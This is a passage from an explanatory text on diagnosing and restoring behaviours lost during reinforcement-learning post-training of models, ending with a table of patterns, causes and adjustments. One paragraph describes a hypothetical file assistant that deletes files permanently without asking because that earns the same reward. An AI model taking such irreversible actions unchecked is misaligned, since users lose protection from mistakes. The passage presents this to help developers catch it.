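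The repair recovered 81% of the loss across six tests, including translation, although its prompts contained only maths and multiple-choice questions. This suggests that much of the ability was still there. The repair also lowered some other scores by two to five points, so preventing the loss may do less harm to other scores.

Sometimes a behaviour disappears because the model has learned a better one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine basic reasoning steps into valid shortcuts while keeping invalid shortcuts rare. A count of the original steps would fall even though the shortcuts achieve the same result.

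The developer has to judge a replacement behaviour by whether it serves the purpose of the original, not by the training reward. If the file assistant stops asking before deletions because it now moves files to a folder where users can restore them, it still protects users from mistakes. Deleting files permanently without asking earns the same reward but no longer protects them.

### From observed pattern to adjustment

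Before changing the anchor, a developer should compare the average reward of episodes with and without the behaviour. In Evon's training, English responses earned 0.17 more reward on average, almost entirely because of two task types, so the reward favoured English even though it did not measure language. In contrast, the Greek models still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time after reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy. That habit was already common, so its survival is weak evidence that habits appearing in 2% of responses would survive too.

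| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The clone rarely shows the behaviour before reinforcement learning | Cloning missed or weakened it | Add varied demonstrations, resample during cloning, or use a policy that can represent several behaviours |
| The policy performs it from saved states but seldom reaches them | Earlier actions lead elsewhere | Improve the earlier actions and keep the saved states in a data anchor |
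| The policy attempts it as often but fails more | Training on other states has damaged the skill | Rehearse complete segments and start some training episodes from saved states |
| The policy rarely attempts it but succeeds when it does, and the behaviour earns less reward | The reward works against it | Correct the reward, or set a separate constraint on the behaviour |
| It earns the same reward as a common alternative but becomes rarer | The common behaviour is crowding it out | Resample it, or give rare successes more reward |
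| It declines even with random rewards | Noise or interference from the updates | Use smaller updates or a stronger anchor on the affected states |
| It survives with uniform cloning but not with advantage weights | The critic undervalues it | Raise the temperature, use uniform weights, or score it with a separate judge |
| It disappears after λ reaches zero | Only the anchor was maintaining it | Keep λ above zero for those demonstrations |
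| Its likelihood falls, but its frequency and success do not | Its wording or movements have changed | Check the detector by hand, and change nothing if the new form works |
| It disappears, and an independent judge prefers what replaced it | The policy has found a better behaviour | Remove the old demonstrations from the anchor |
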